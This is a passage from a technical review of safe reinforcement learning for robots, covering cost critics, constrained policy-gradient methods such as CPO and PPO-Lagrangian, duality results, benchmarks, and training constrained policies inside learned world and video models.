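Many methods take the minimum of two reward critics' estimates to counter overestimation. Doing the same for cost makes the agent underestimate danger. Latyshev and colleagues tested three ways of combining the estimates of SPOWL's five cost critics in the training target. With the minimum, predicted cost was too low and the agent committed dangerous violations. With the maximum, predicted cost was too high and the learned behaviour was worse, while the average avoided both extremes.

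The choice matters so much partly because bootstrapping accumulates bias. If the maximum exceeds the average by 0.05 each time the agent computes a target, then at γ = 0.99 the bias builds up to 0.05 × 0.99/0.01, or about 5. This is twice the discounted cost of an episode with 25 evenly spread unsafe steps out of 1,000. The minimum can produce an error of the same size in the other direction.

Latyshev and colleagues also varied how the policy combines the critics' estimates when it trains to reduce cost. Taking the maximum was generally safer than taking the average, but on two tasks it reduced reward without making the agent safer. A single critic did worse than five, and using more than five brought no significant improvement. They chose the average of five critics. For reward, they kept a pessimistic estimate, the lower of the estimates from two critics drawn at random.

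This makes RAVL's remedy harder to apply to cost. RAVL uses the lowest reward estimate, and the cautious equivalent for cost is the highest estimate, but using that everywhere would inflate the critic's values. A designer could use the highest estimate only in states where the cost critics disagree unusually strongly and the average elsewhere, although neither paper tests this combination.

SPOWL's multiplier on cost also depends on the cost critic's estimate, so an underestimate both makes an action look safer and reduces the weight on avoiding cost. Adjusting the multiplier based on the measured cost of real episodes would prevent the second effect.

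### Warning signs

The simplest check for divergence is whether any value estimate falls outside the possible range. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max and continue indefinitely, every true value lies between r_min/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ). With costs of 0 or 1 and γ = 0.99, a cost critic should stay between 0 and 100. This check would have immediately detected the divergence of some of the failing MBPO critics, which reached about −100 million on tasks whose rewards were never negative.

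Clipping estimates to the possible range limits the damage but can hide the cause, so the designer should log them before clipping. The range is also too wide to catch moderate errors. If an episode's real discounted cost is 2.5, an estimate of 50 is 20 times too high but raises no alarm. An estimate of 0 is always within the range, including when the robot is about to hit someone. The designer therefore needs other checks as well:

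| Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Estimated cost differs from the discounted cost of complete real episodes | The cost critic is inflated or deflated |
| Error is much higher for the current policy's actions than for held-out recorded ones | The buffer lacks the actions that the targets use |
| Average reward or cost differs between imagined and real steps from similar states and actions | The model is biased, possibly because of poorly scaled outputs |
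| Values keep rising while the sampled rewards or costs do not | Bootstrapping is amplifying an error |
| Critics disagree most about the last states of rollouts | Rollouts stop at states whose values the agent never trains |

The designer should run the cost checks separately on states close to hazards, as with tests of the world model. The complete episodes must also come from the current policy, or the comparison will mix the critic's error with differences between policies.

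A run that triggers an alarm early in training may still recover, since most of the inflated values in the Atari experiments eventually came down. However, Voelcker and colleagues found that the effects of severe early overestimation took a long time to fade. An Atari agent can play badly in the meantime without hurting anyone, but a robot should stop acting on its estimates in the real world, or hand control to a trusted fallback, until they again match the costs it has measured.

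## Constraint methods for policy gradients

Unlike a greedy Q-learning agent, a policy-gradient agent can randomise between actions. When average cost is limited, the best policy sometimes has to do this. The methods for keeping the agent within the limit differ mainly in how quickly they respond to excess cost and whether they need a safe policy to start from.

### The policy gradient and PPO

The basic update moves the policy's parameters in the direction

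ĝ = average of ∇ log π(a|s) · A(s, a)

over steps that the current policy has collected. The gradient of log π(a|s) is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. A positive advantage A moves the policy in that direction, and a negative one moves it the opposite way.

Each batch of data is good for only one such step. If the learner takes many steps on the same batch, the policy can change so much that it performs far worse. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, solved this by limiting how much the learner can gain from changing an action's probability. Let "ratio" be the new probability of the action divided by the old one. PPO maximises the average of

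min(ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose an action has a probability of 0.5 and an advantage of 1. The objective rises until the probability reaches 0.6 and then stays flat. With an advantage of −1, the learner gains nothing by lowering the probability below 0.4. If an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient can still correct the mistake.

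On seven simulated robot tasks, PPO averaged a score of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

Clipping slows changes in the policy regardless of their effect on cost. If a shortcut through a danger zone has a positive advantage and a probability of 0.05, and each update raises that probability by 20 per cent, the probability reaches 0.92 after 16 updates. Clipping also doesn't strictly limit change, because all states share one network and an update for one state can push the probability ratio in another above 1.2.

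### Constrained Policy Optimization

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, sets an explicit limit δ on the average KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. The policies within that limit form the *trust region*. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, added a cost constraint to each update. Their method, CPO, has to predict the cost of a new policy before running it, so it uses a *surrogate*:

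predicted cost = J_c(π_old) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

A_c, the cost advantage, is how much more future cost an action brings than the old policy's average. The actions come from the new policy and the states from the old policy's data. CPO looks for the policy with the highest average reward advantage among those in the trust region whose predicted cost is at most d.

For a neural network, this problem is too expensive to solve exactly, so CPO replaces the curves with straight lines near the current parameters. It chooses a parameter change Δ that solves:

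maximise g·Δ subject to (J_c − d) + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

Here g and b are the gradients of the reward and cost surrogates, and H measures how strongly each parameter affects the policy.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, speed near hazards and directness of steering. Let g = (2, 1) and b = (4, 0), so only speed affects cost. The budget is 25, and the trust region allows steps of length up to 1.

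| Current cost | Step (speed, steering) | Predicted new cost | Predicted change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | (0.25, 0.97) | 25 | +1.47 |
| 28 | (−0.75, 0.66) | 25 | −0.84 |
| 30 | (−1, 0) | 26 | −2 |

At a cost of 24, the agent can speed up a little and puts most of the step into steering. At 28, it has to slow down but can still improve its steering. At 30, no step in the trust region gets back to the budget, so CPO takes a *recovery step*, which ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as the trust region allows:

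Δ = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b

After choosing a step, CPO shortens it until the surrogates, estimated from the batch, satisfy the constraints.

Achiam and colleagues prove that if an update solves the surrogate problem exactly, the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_c / (1 − γ)²

where ε_c is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_c = 1, the bound allows an excess of 1,400, although the discounted cost cannot exceed 100 if each step costs at most 1. To limit the excess to 1, δ would have to be about 0.000000005, and the policy would hardly change. They also derived an update that guarantees the budget itself, provided that the first policy is safe, but expected its steps to be too small for practical use.

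In practice, the linear approximations are accurate only for small steps, the cost critic may be wrong, and the measured cost is noisy. If the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 30, an average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 5.5, so an agent with a measured average cost of 25 could easily have a true average of 30.

Achiam and colleagues therefore added a safety margin. They trained a model to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and added this probability to the cost. In their experiments, this almost completely offset the approximation errors, and CPO stayed close to the budget with simulated point, ant and humanoid robots. A fixed penalty was much harder to set. In one ant task, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 the agent never learned to earn reward.

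Recovery steps can also trap an agent in behaviour that is safe but useless. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, give an example with a budget of zero. An agent can enter a second state, where one action is safe and another sometimes causes harm. The best policy always enters and takes the safe action, for a return of γ. But at first the agent sometimes takes the harmful action, so entering more often raises its expected cost. CPO therefore never increases the probability of entering, and if that probability starts at 0.3, the return can never exceed 0.3γ. SB-TRPO instead requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, which leaves room to learn the safe action in the second state.

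### PPO-Lagrangian and the delay in its multiplier

PPO-Lagrangian puts an adjustable price λ on cost. It replaces the advantage in PPO's objective with

A(s, a) − λ · A_c(s, a)

and, after measuring the average cost of recent episodes, updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − d))

Suppose a shortcut has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3. At λ = 0.5 the combined advantage is 0.5, so the shortcut becomes more likely. At λ = 1 it is −1, so the shortcut becomes less likely. If the cost critic wrongly estimates the cost advantage as 1, λ has to rise above 2 before the robot starts to avoid the shortcut. The measured cost will keep raising λ, but the robot keeps entering the danger zone until λ passes 2. If the critic misses the danger entirely, its estimate of the cost advantage is 0, and no value of λ makes the shortcut less likely.

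The multiplier responds late even when every estimate is correct. Suppose each policy update changes the cost by 10(1 − λ). With λ = 0, the pursuit of reward raises the cost by 10 per update, and with λ = 1, the penalty cancels this increase. The budget is 25 and α is 0.02. In each round, the agent measures its cost, updates λ and then updates the policy. The last two columns of the table are for a version with a correction to λ, described in the next part.

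| Update | Cost | λ | Cost with correction | λ with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 1 | 35 | 0.20 | 35 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 43 | 0.56 | 39 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 47 | 1.01 | 39 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 47 | 1.45 | 36 | 1.39 |
| 6 | 35 | 2.00 | 28 | 1.28 |
| 8 | 15 | 1.79 | 23 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.98 | 23 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 7 | 0.18 | 24 | 0.94 |
| 14 | 26 | 0.01 | 25 | 0.97 |

Without the correction, λ is only 0.20 when the cost is already 10 over budget. It passes 1 at update 3, when the cost is near its peak, and keeps rising while the cost exceeds the budget. By update 6 it is twice the required value, so the cost falls far below the budget, λ gradually declines, and the cycle repeats.

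The cost averages 25 over the cycle, so the cost rate looks acceptable. But six of the 14 policies exceed the budget, two of them by almost 90 per cent, and whether the final policy is safe depends on when training stops. Real training is noisier, and the swings may shrink over time. Still, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports oscillation, or overshoot that settled slowly, in most Safety Gym environments. It adds that the convergence proofs for such methods assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, so training may produce many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

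The starting value of λ also matters. In two simple tasks, Achiam and colleagues started a similar method at λ = 1,000, which kept the agent within budget but could greatly reduce its return. A high starting value may not keep the agent within budget for long. In one ant task, the constraint held until the agent learned to run, around iteration 350, and the cost then rose faster than λ could adjust.

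### PID control

Control engineers would recognise the update of λ as *integral* control, which reacts to the accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues add a *proportional* term, which reacts to the current error, and a *derivative* term, which reacts to a rising cost. With e = J_c − d, the update becomes:

- I ← max(0, I + e)
- λ = max(0, K_P · e + K_I · I + K_D · max(0, J_c − previous J_c))

With K_P = K_D = 0, this is the ordinary multiplier. The corrected columns in the table use K_P = 0.04 and K_I = 0.02. The proportional term raises λ to 0.60 as soon as the cost reaches 35 and lowers it as the cost falls. The cost peaks at 39 and then settles close to the budget. A derivative term can raise λ before the cost exceeds the budget. If the cost has just risen from 15 to 25, K_D = 0.04 sets λ to 0.4 while the agent is still on budget, and the cost later peaks at 36.

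A large λ can also destabilise learning by making the policy's steps too big. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the whole objective by 1 + λ. At λ = 4, the weights are 0.2 for reward and 0.8 for cost.

In experiments with four combinations of robot and task, proportional control reduced total constraint violation during training over a wide range of the integral gain K_I. Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but the Lagrange multiplier λ then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 changed how training unfolded, because the right λ became 10 times larger. Scaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient almost eliminated this effect.

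Other researchers have had less success with PID control. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between PID and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. In its Car Goal task, PID had a slightly lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7), but its worst 1 per cent of episodes had costs above 83, against 64 for the ordinary multiplier. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID with several constraints at once and got fairly stable results only in a narrow range of settings, such as K_I = 0.001. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a newer controller that estimates and offsets the disturbances that push the cost away from its target. This controller includes PID and the ordinary multiplier as special cases and reduced oscillation further in simulation.

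### Quadratic penalties, barriers and projections

The *augmented Lagrangian* adds a quadratic penalty to the objective. For a budget that the agent may undershoot, the standard form is:

J(π) − [max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))² − λ²] / (2η)

The coefficient η sets the strength of the penalty. In the gradient of this expression, cost has a weight of max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), so with η = 0.04 the weight rises by 0.4 as soon as the agent is 10 over budget. This damps oscillation much as proportional control does. *PPO-EAL* (2026) combines this penalty with PPO and clips both the reward and cost surrogates.

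A single λ weights cost equally in every state. Some methods train a network to give each state its own multiplier, so that cost matters more near hazards. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such a network can worsen the oscillation and can generalise too far, penalising safe states near a hazard. Its remedy also uses an augmented Lagrangian.

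A *log barrier* makes cost more expensive as the agent approaches the budget:

J(π) + μ · log(d − J_c(π))

A log barrier gives cost a weight of μ/(d − J_c), where d is the budget and J_c is the agent's current cost. With μ = 1, the weight is 0.1 when the agent is 10 below the budget, 1 when it is 1 below, and 10 when it is 0.1 below. The weight responds without delay because it depends directly on the current cost. However, the logarithm is undefined at or above the budget, so the agent needs a safe policy to start from. Stooke and colleagues point out that random starting policies and noisy cost estimates can both cause problems. For example, if the budget is 25, a policy with a true cost of 24 but a measured cost of 26 has no barrier value. The barrier also leaves some of the budget unused. If the ideal weight on cost is 0.5 and μ is 1, the agent stops about 2 below the budget.

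*Projection methods* such as PCPO first take a step that improves reward, then move to the nearest policy that appears to meet the constraint. In the CPO example with a current cost of 24, the best step for reward alone is (0.89, 0.45), and projection cuts it to (0.25, 0.45). The predicted gain in return is 0.95, compared with 1.47 for CPO, because CPO uses the rest of the trust region to improve steering. CUP also projects onto a feasible set but uses different estimates of reward and cost. FOCOPS finds an ideal policy without considering whether the network can represent it, then fits the network to that policy. In all three methods, underestimating the cost can make an unsafe policy look feasible.

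### What duality guarantees

All the multiplier methods assume that some price on cost leads to the best policy within budget. For a given λ, define the *dual function* as

D(λ) = max over π of J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

This value is an upper bound on the best return within the budget, because any policy within the budget has a penalised value at least as high as its return. The tightest of these bounds is the lowest value of D over all λ ≥ 0.

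In the earlier robot example, the budget is 25, the fast route has a return of 10 and a cost of 40, and the slow route has a return of 4 and no cost. The dual function is the larger of 10 − 15λ and 4 + 25λ. Its minimum is 7.75, at λ = 0.15, which equals the return of the best random mixture of routes within budget. A robot that must always take the same route can achieve a return of only 4 within budget, so for such policies the bound is 3.75 above the best return.

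*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded, some policy has a cost strictly below the budget, and the agent can use any stochastic policy. The proof describes each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. For any weighted average of two policies' frequencies, there is a policy with exactly those frequencies. Return and cost are both linear in the frequencies, so this policy's return and cost are the same weighted average of the original two policies' returns and costs.

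A neural network can represent only some policies. If it can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total error of ε in every state, the gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). With rewards and costs of at most 1, a multiplier of 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2, which is small compared with a maximum return of 100. But Paternain and colleagues concede that the usual networks aren't this flexible, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. For example, a policy that draws steering angles from a single bell curve can't steer left and right around an obstacle equally often, because the curve would peak straight ahead, where the obstacle is.

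They also prove that alternating between training the policy and updating λ approaches the best value, but only if training nearly solves the penalised problem each time. PPO-Lagrangian usually makes just a few policy updates between changes to λ, so it may not meet this condition. The theorem also doesn't cover the intermediate policies. Even the ideal λ may not determine the final policy, because the robot's two routes tie at λ = 0.15.

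A budget of zero breaks the second condition, because no policy can have a cost below zero. Wagner and colleagues note that λ can then only rise. The agent can remain unsafe for a long time if λ starts too low, or permanently overcautious if it starts too high.

Duality can also fail if the constraint must hold for every environment in a set. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the duality gap is zero when the agent knows the transition probabilities and positive when it knows only their range. An agent that plans for the worst case of an uncertain world model could face the same problem.

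### Two benchmarks with opposite rankings

In 2019, Ray and colleagues compared these methods on 18 Safety Gym environments with a cost limit of 25. CPO earned 78 per cent of plain PPO's return, but its cost above the limit was still 59 per cent of PPO's. PPO-Lagrangian earned 24 per cent of PPO's return with 3 per cent of its excess cost, and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 33 per cent of the return with 2 per cent of the excess cost. On the four-legged Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned almost no reward.

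This contradicted the original CPO results. Ray and colleagues suggest that their environments were harder and that approximation errors kept CPO from satisfying its constraints. They also left out the learned failure predictor that served as CPO's safety margin, so the comparison probably understates the full method's performance.

Results also depend on the implementation. Ji and colleagues compared implementations of the same algorithms. For CPO, the ratio of average reward to average cost was 0.56 in one library, 0.27 in another and 0.17 in a third.

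Wagner and colleagues ran a newer comparison on seven tasks, with five random seeds each and a budget of zero. For the Point robot on level 2 of the Goal task, the results were:

| Method | Return | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.1 | 17 |
| PPO with PID control | −2.3 | 17 |
| PCPO | −1.6 | 18 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 |
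| CUP | 7.2 | 110 |

CPO had a lower cost than PPO-Lagrangian on this task and on the other six. But CPO's return was negative on five of the seven, which fits the example of an agent whose recovery steps keep it from useful behaviour. For comparison, plain PPO had a return of about 26 on this task in the experiments by Ji and colleagues.

The researchers compared their own method with rivals at default settings, and most of those rivals were designed for a positive budget. Raising the budget to 15 didn't help the rivals much. On the easier tasks, costs rose with little gain in reward, and on the harder ones, reward rose modestly but safety clearly fell. None of the methods was close to perfectly safe on the harder tasks. Even CPO, which did best of the methods in the table on the Point Goal task, had a violation in 14 per cent of its episodes. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards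 at deployment.

Some of the difficulty comes from learning without a model. Ray and colleagues observe that an agent with no replay buffer or model must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. The same update rules can run on data generated by a learned model, but they then depend on the model's cost predictions.

The main options for a designer choosing among these methods are:

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | How it typically fails |
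|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Gradients of reward and cost, a trust region and a line search | A limit on the violation after each exact update, usually too loose to be useful | Approximation errors keep cost over budget, or recovery steps prevent useful learning |
| PPO-Lagrangian | A cost critic, measured costs and a step size for λ | The best policy within budget in the long run, under strong assumptions; no limit during training | Cost oscillates around the budget |
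| PID control | The same, plus two more settings to tune | No limit during training | Settings that work for one constraint can fail with several |
| Augmented Lagrangian | A multiplier and a penalty strength η | Convergence under assumptions; no limit during training | A poorly chosen η leaves oscillation or suppresses reward |
| Log barrier | A safe starting policy and accurate cost estimates | Stays within budget if every estimate is accurate and every step small enough | Undefined after a violation, and leaves some budget unused |
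| Projection | A reward step and an estimate of which policies are feasible | Each update meets the estimated constraint, apart from approximation error | Underestimated cost makes unsafe policies look feasible |

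## Training a constrained policy inside a learned model

PPO-Lagrangian and CPO learn only from the current policy's data, so they need new episodes after every update. If each update takes 30 episodes and each episode contains 25 unsafe steps, 1,000 updates involve 750,000 unsafe steps. A world model can replace most of these with harmless imagined steps. However, the policy then learns to keep the cost predicted by the model within the budget, and its real cost can be considerably higher.

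### How policy search finds the model's errors

Every update needs rollouts from the current policy, but the model is most accurate in states that earlier policies visited, because those policies collected its training data. As training changes the robot's behaviour, the imagined rollouts move into states where the model has less data.

Suppose a robot has never driven faster than 1 metre per second, and needs 0.5 metres to stop from that speed. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, but the model has learned a roughly linear relationship, so it predicts 1 metre at twice the speed, when the real distance is 2 metres. A policy that drives at 2 metres per second and brakes 1.2 metres before a danger zone stops 0.2 metres short of the zone in the model but 0.8 metres inside it in reality.

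Even if the model overestimates cost as often as it underestimates it, optimisation favours policies whose cost the model underestimates. Suppose 100 policies each have a true cost of 30, the budget is 25, and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. On average, 16 of the policies appear to meet the budget, and the lowest prediction is about 17.5, although that policy's true cost is still 30. With 1,000 policies, the lowest prediction averages about 13.8. A more accurate model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a standard deviation of 2, the lowest of 100 predictions still averages about 25, which is roughly the budget.

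Gradient training has the same bias, even though it doesn't compare separate policies. The gradient of the predicted cost is the gradient of the true cost plus the gradient of the model's error. If the last two are unrelated, they are nearly at right angles in a policy with many parameters. If they are also equally large, a small step reduces the predicted cost by about twice as much as the true cost. About half of the apparent improvement then comes from the model increasingly underestimating the cost.

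Nothing checks the policy after training ends. A planner can correct some of its earlier mistakes by replanning from the robot's actual position, but a policy that has learned to brake too late will keep doing so.

These failures are not inevitable. Driving at the new speed for a while gives the model the data it lacks, and small updates make the policy less likely to move beyond the data. Testing the chosen policy on real episodes, or in a second model with unrelated errors, also removes the selection effect and would give an average cost estimate of 30. However, a second model trained on the same slow driving would probably make the same error about stopping distance.

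### A multiplier set by imagined cost

The multiplier λ responds only to the cost used to update it. Suppose the model underestimates the cost by 30 per cent, which is close to the shortfalls Shmueli and Shperberg measured in their worst cases. If λ is updated using imagined cost, it stops rising when that cost reaches the budget of 25. The true cost is then 25/0.7 = 35.7. More training doesn't help, because the imagined cost already equals the budget.

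The simplest remedy is to update λ from real episodes and use the model only for the policy's gradient. λ then keeps rising until the real cost is 25, at which point the imagined cost is 17.5. The designer doesn't need to know how large the model's bias is, and the correction adjusts if the bias changes.

Real episodes are slow to collect, though, and their costs vary so much that estimating the average precisely can take hundreds of episodes. The remedy also fails for hazards that are missing from the model. If such a hazard causes 30 of a real cost of 35, raising λ can remove at most the other 5. λ then rises without limit, and the robot becomes extremely cautious around the hazards it can predict while still hitting the others.

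### A bound that combines policy change and model error

Zanger and colleagues worked out how much the real cost can rise when an update relies on a model. If π is the current policy and π′ the updated one, then:

J_c(π′) ≤ J_c(π) + L/(1 − γ) + 4δε/(1 − γ)

L is the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions, as estimated in the model. The last term allows for error, with

ε = ε_π ε_m + γ/(1 − γ) · (ε_π² + 2 ε_π ε_m)

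Here ε_π is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities in any state, and ε_m is the largest error in the model's transition probabilities. Both are measured in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The residual δ is the cost critic's largest one-step error, where the error is the cost of a step plus the value of the next state, minus the value of the current one.

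The main step of the proof compares the states that the new policy visits in reality with those that the old policy visits in the model. At each step, a changed action or a wrong prediction can separate the two trajectories, and they may never meet again. The total difference between the two sets of visits is therefore at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the average policy change and the average model error. Summing costs over the whole future introduces a second factor of 1/(1 − γ), so the bound grows quickly with γ.

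Suppose an update changes action probabilities by at most 0.01, the model's error is at most 0.05, and δ is 1. The budget of 25 per 1,000 steps has to be discounted too:

| Quantity | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Error term | 44 | 0.42 |
| Error term with a perfect model | 4.0 | 0.04 |
| Discounted budget | 2.5 | 0.25 |

At γ = 0.99, the possible error is about 17 times the budget. Lowering γ to 0.9 shrinks both the error term and the budget, but the error term is still larger. To bring the error term down to 0.5 at γ = 0.99, an update could change action probabilities by only about 0.000125. No practical algorithm could learn with updates that small, so the bound doesn't certify the updates used in practice.

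The bound is more useful for showing that policy change and model error multiply each other. Their product accounts for nearly all of the 44. If the policy doesn't change, the error term is zero however bad the model is, because the same policy has the same cost in the same world. This is a good reason to make smaller updates when the model is poor. The bound also starts from J_c(π), the real cost of the current policy, so the designer has to measure that cost outside the model.

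### Mixing in real data and stopping rollouts early

Zanger and colleagues built the CMBPO algorithm on this analysis, replacing the largest errors with averages, which an agent can estimate. CMBPO uses CPO to limit policy change and predicted cost, and adds a limit on model error. The agent can't measure that error directly, so it uses the disagreement between the networks in its ensemble instead.

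CMBPO stays within the limit by mixing real steps into the training data. If α is the share of real steps, then (1 − α) times the average disagreement must not exceed the limit. Suppose training starts with a disagreement of 1 and 40 per cent real data, which sets the limit at 0.6. If the policy moves into unfamiliar states and disagreement doubles, the real share has to rise to 70 per cent. If disagreement falls to 0.6, the agent can train on imagined data alone.

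CMBPO also adds up the disagreement along each imagined rollout and ends the rollout when the total reaches a second limit. The designer sets this limit by choosing an initial rollout length, such as 5 steps. If the disagreement per step later halves, rollouts can run for 10 steps. Rollouts therefore last longer in familiar states than in unfamiliar ones. Neither remedy helps with an error that all the networks share, because the disagreement stays low.

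In the tests, one simulated Ant robot had to keep its distance from walls that could topple, another had to stay inside a corridor while running in a circle, and a HalfCheetah had to avoid getting too close to an object moving ahead of it. CMBPO matched the final performance of the model-free methods with 10 to 20 times fewer real samples. The total cost before each method produced a policy that met both the constraint and a set return was:

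| Task | CMBPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant near walls | 18,000 | 527,000 | 422,000 | 385,000 |
| HalfCheetah behind an object | 58,000 | 100,000 | 515,000 | 223,000 |
| Ant in a circle | 107,000 | 2,395,000 | 1,548,000 | 1,576,000 |

CPO is the most informative comparison because CMBPO uses the same update rule. Adding the model reduced total cost by a factor of 29 on the first task, only 1.7 on the second, and 22 on the third. These are averages over four training runs for CMBPO and two for the other methods.

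CMBPO stayed within its budget slightly less consistently during training than the other safe methods. Zanger and colleagues attribute this to poor advantage estimates early on, which affect short imagined rollouts more because a larger part of each estimate comes from the critic. CMBPO therefore reduces total harm mainly by needing fewer steps, and a designer who needs every intermediate policy to stay within budget may not benefit.

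The critics' estimates often deteriorated, sometimes permanently, when a fixed schedule replaced the adaptive rollout length. Using a constant share of real data instead of the adaptive mixture had a much less clear effect. The evidence is therefore stronger for limiting rollouts by disagreement than for adapting the share of real data.

### PPO-Lagrangian with a tightened budget

Jayant and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm*, combined a learned model with PPO-Lagrangian. Their method, MBPPO-Lagrangian, repeats the following steps:

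1. The current policy collects real episodes.
2. An ensemble of eight networks learns to predict the next state.
3. The policy generates imagined rollouts of 80 steps, with a randomly chosen network predicting each step.
4. The imagined cost updates λ, and PPO updates the policy several times.
5. The agent tests the new policy in the six most accurate networks. If it earns more reward than the previous policy in at least four of them, training continues in the same model. Otherwise, the agent goes back to collecting real data.

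The last step makes it harder for a policy to exploit the errors of one network. But it compares only reward, so a policy can pass even if its cost has risen in every network.

Real episodes lasted 750 steps and imagined rollouts only 80, so each rollout missed most of an episode's cost. Jayant and Bhatnagar first tried reducing the cost limit in proportion, but the real cost still exceeded the original limit. They attribute this to errors in the model. Discounting probably contributed too, because their algorithm discounts the imagined cost, which lowers the total by almost another third if the cost is spread evenly over the 80 steps.

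They therefore multiplied the budget by a tunable factor β. With a budget of 18, a proportional share for 80 steps would be 1.9, but they used β = 0.02, which allows only 0.36. This is a practical way to handle a biased multiplier, and λ still takes little computation to update. However, checking whether β is strict enough requires real episodes, and setting it too low reduces reward. A β that works for one policy may also stop working when the model's bias changes.

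Jayant and Bhatnagar tested the method on the Point and Car robots in Safety Gym's Goal task, with 15 hazards and a state description that made the dynamics easier to learn. After 450,000 real steps, it earned about as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian did after 2 million, and it stayed within the budget. Total violations during training fell by about 60 per cent. However, the method needed much more computation, taking about six hours for 450,000 steps, compared with three minutes for PPO-Lagrangian.

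The method failed on the four-legged Doggo robot, with a final return of −0.7, compared with 1.6 for PPO-Lagrangian and 21 for plain PPO. Jayant and Bhatnagar point out that an agent under a constraint explores less, so the same number of steps gives the model less varied data. In a simpler task, the model's error fell faster when the agent explored without a constraint.

### Gradients that pass through the model

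MBPPO-Lagrangian only samples outcomes from its model. Because a learned model is a neural network, an agent can also differentiate through it to compute how a small change in an early action would change the cost many steps later. With a few short rollouts, this can give a much less noisy gradient than sampling does, but the gradient becomes unreliable over long rollouts.

The cost at step 50 depends on the state at step 50, which depends on the state at step 49, and so on back to the first action. The chain rule multiplies the sensitivities of all these steps. If each step amplifies a small change by a factor of 1.2, the first action's effect grows about 9,100-fold over 50 steps, and a few sensitive rollouts dominate the update. If each step shrinks the change to 0.8 of its size, only about 0.00001 of the effect remains, and the agent hardly learns from the delayed consequences of its actions.

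Errors in the sensitivities multiply too. If the model's sensitivity is 5 per cent too high at each step, the gradient after 50 steps is about 11 times too large. A low prediction error doesn't rule this out, because training fits the model's outputs and not their slopes. For example, a sinusoidal error in the predicted position with an amplitude of 1 millimetre and a wavelength of 1 centimetre has a slope of up to 0.63. If the true slope is 0.5, the model's slope can have the wrong sign, and the gradient update can then make the policy turn towards an obstacle.

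Safety costs make the problem worse because many of them are discontinuous. For example, the cost may be 1 inside a danger zone and 0 outside, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the edge. A learned cost predictor smooths the jump, but a robot heading for the middle of a large zone may still get almost no indication of which way to turn. Contact with an object also changes the robot's motion abruptly, and the gradient on one side of the contact gives no information about the other side.

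Shortening the rollout limits how much a change is amplified. If each step multiplies a change by 1.2, ten steps multiply it by only about 6. However, a cost critic then has to estimate all costs after the tenth step, which introduces its own error. Methods that only sample outcomes don't need gradients through the model. They do need many more rollouts, which take little compute in a small model but a lot in one that generates video.

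### Video models trained for reward alone

Vision-language-action models are large robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movement. Several recent methods train them inside a model that generates video. Most of these methods reward task success and have no cost signal, but they are still relevant to safety because they have to deal with the same drift between policy and model.

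In *WMPO*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that a video model trained mainly on successful demonstrations can't simulate failures accurately, so they fine-tuned theirs on episodes collected by the policy, including its mistakes. In one task, the robot had to fit a square onto a stick. The original policy had been trained without examples of collisions, and it kept pushing the square against the stick until time ran out. After training in the video model, the policy lifted the square, realigned it and tried again.

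With 128 real episodes per task, WMPO raised average success on four simulated tasks from 34 to 47 per cent, while the best alternative reached 37 per cent with the same real data. With 1,280 episodes, WMPO reached 58 per cent and the best alternative reached 42 per cent. On a real robot, success at fitting the square rose from 53 to 70 per cent across 30 trials.

WMPO uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces PPO's critic with a comparison between rollouts. The agent generates a group of rollouts from the same starting state, which is easy in a learned model but hard with a real robot. The advantage of each rollout is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two rollouts out of eight succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.7 and each failure has an advantage of −0.6.

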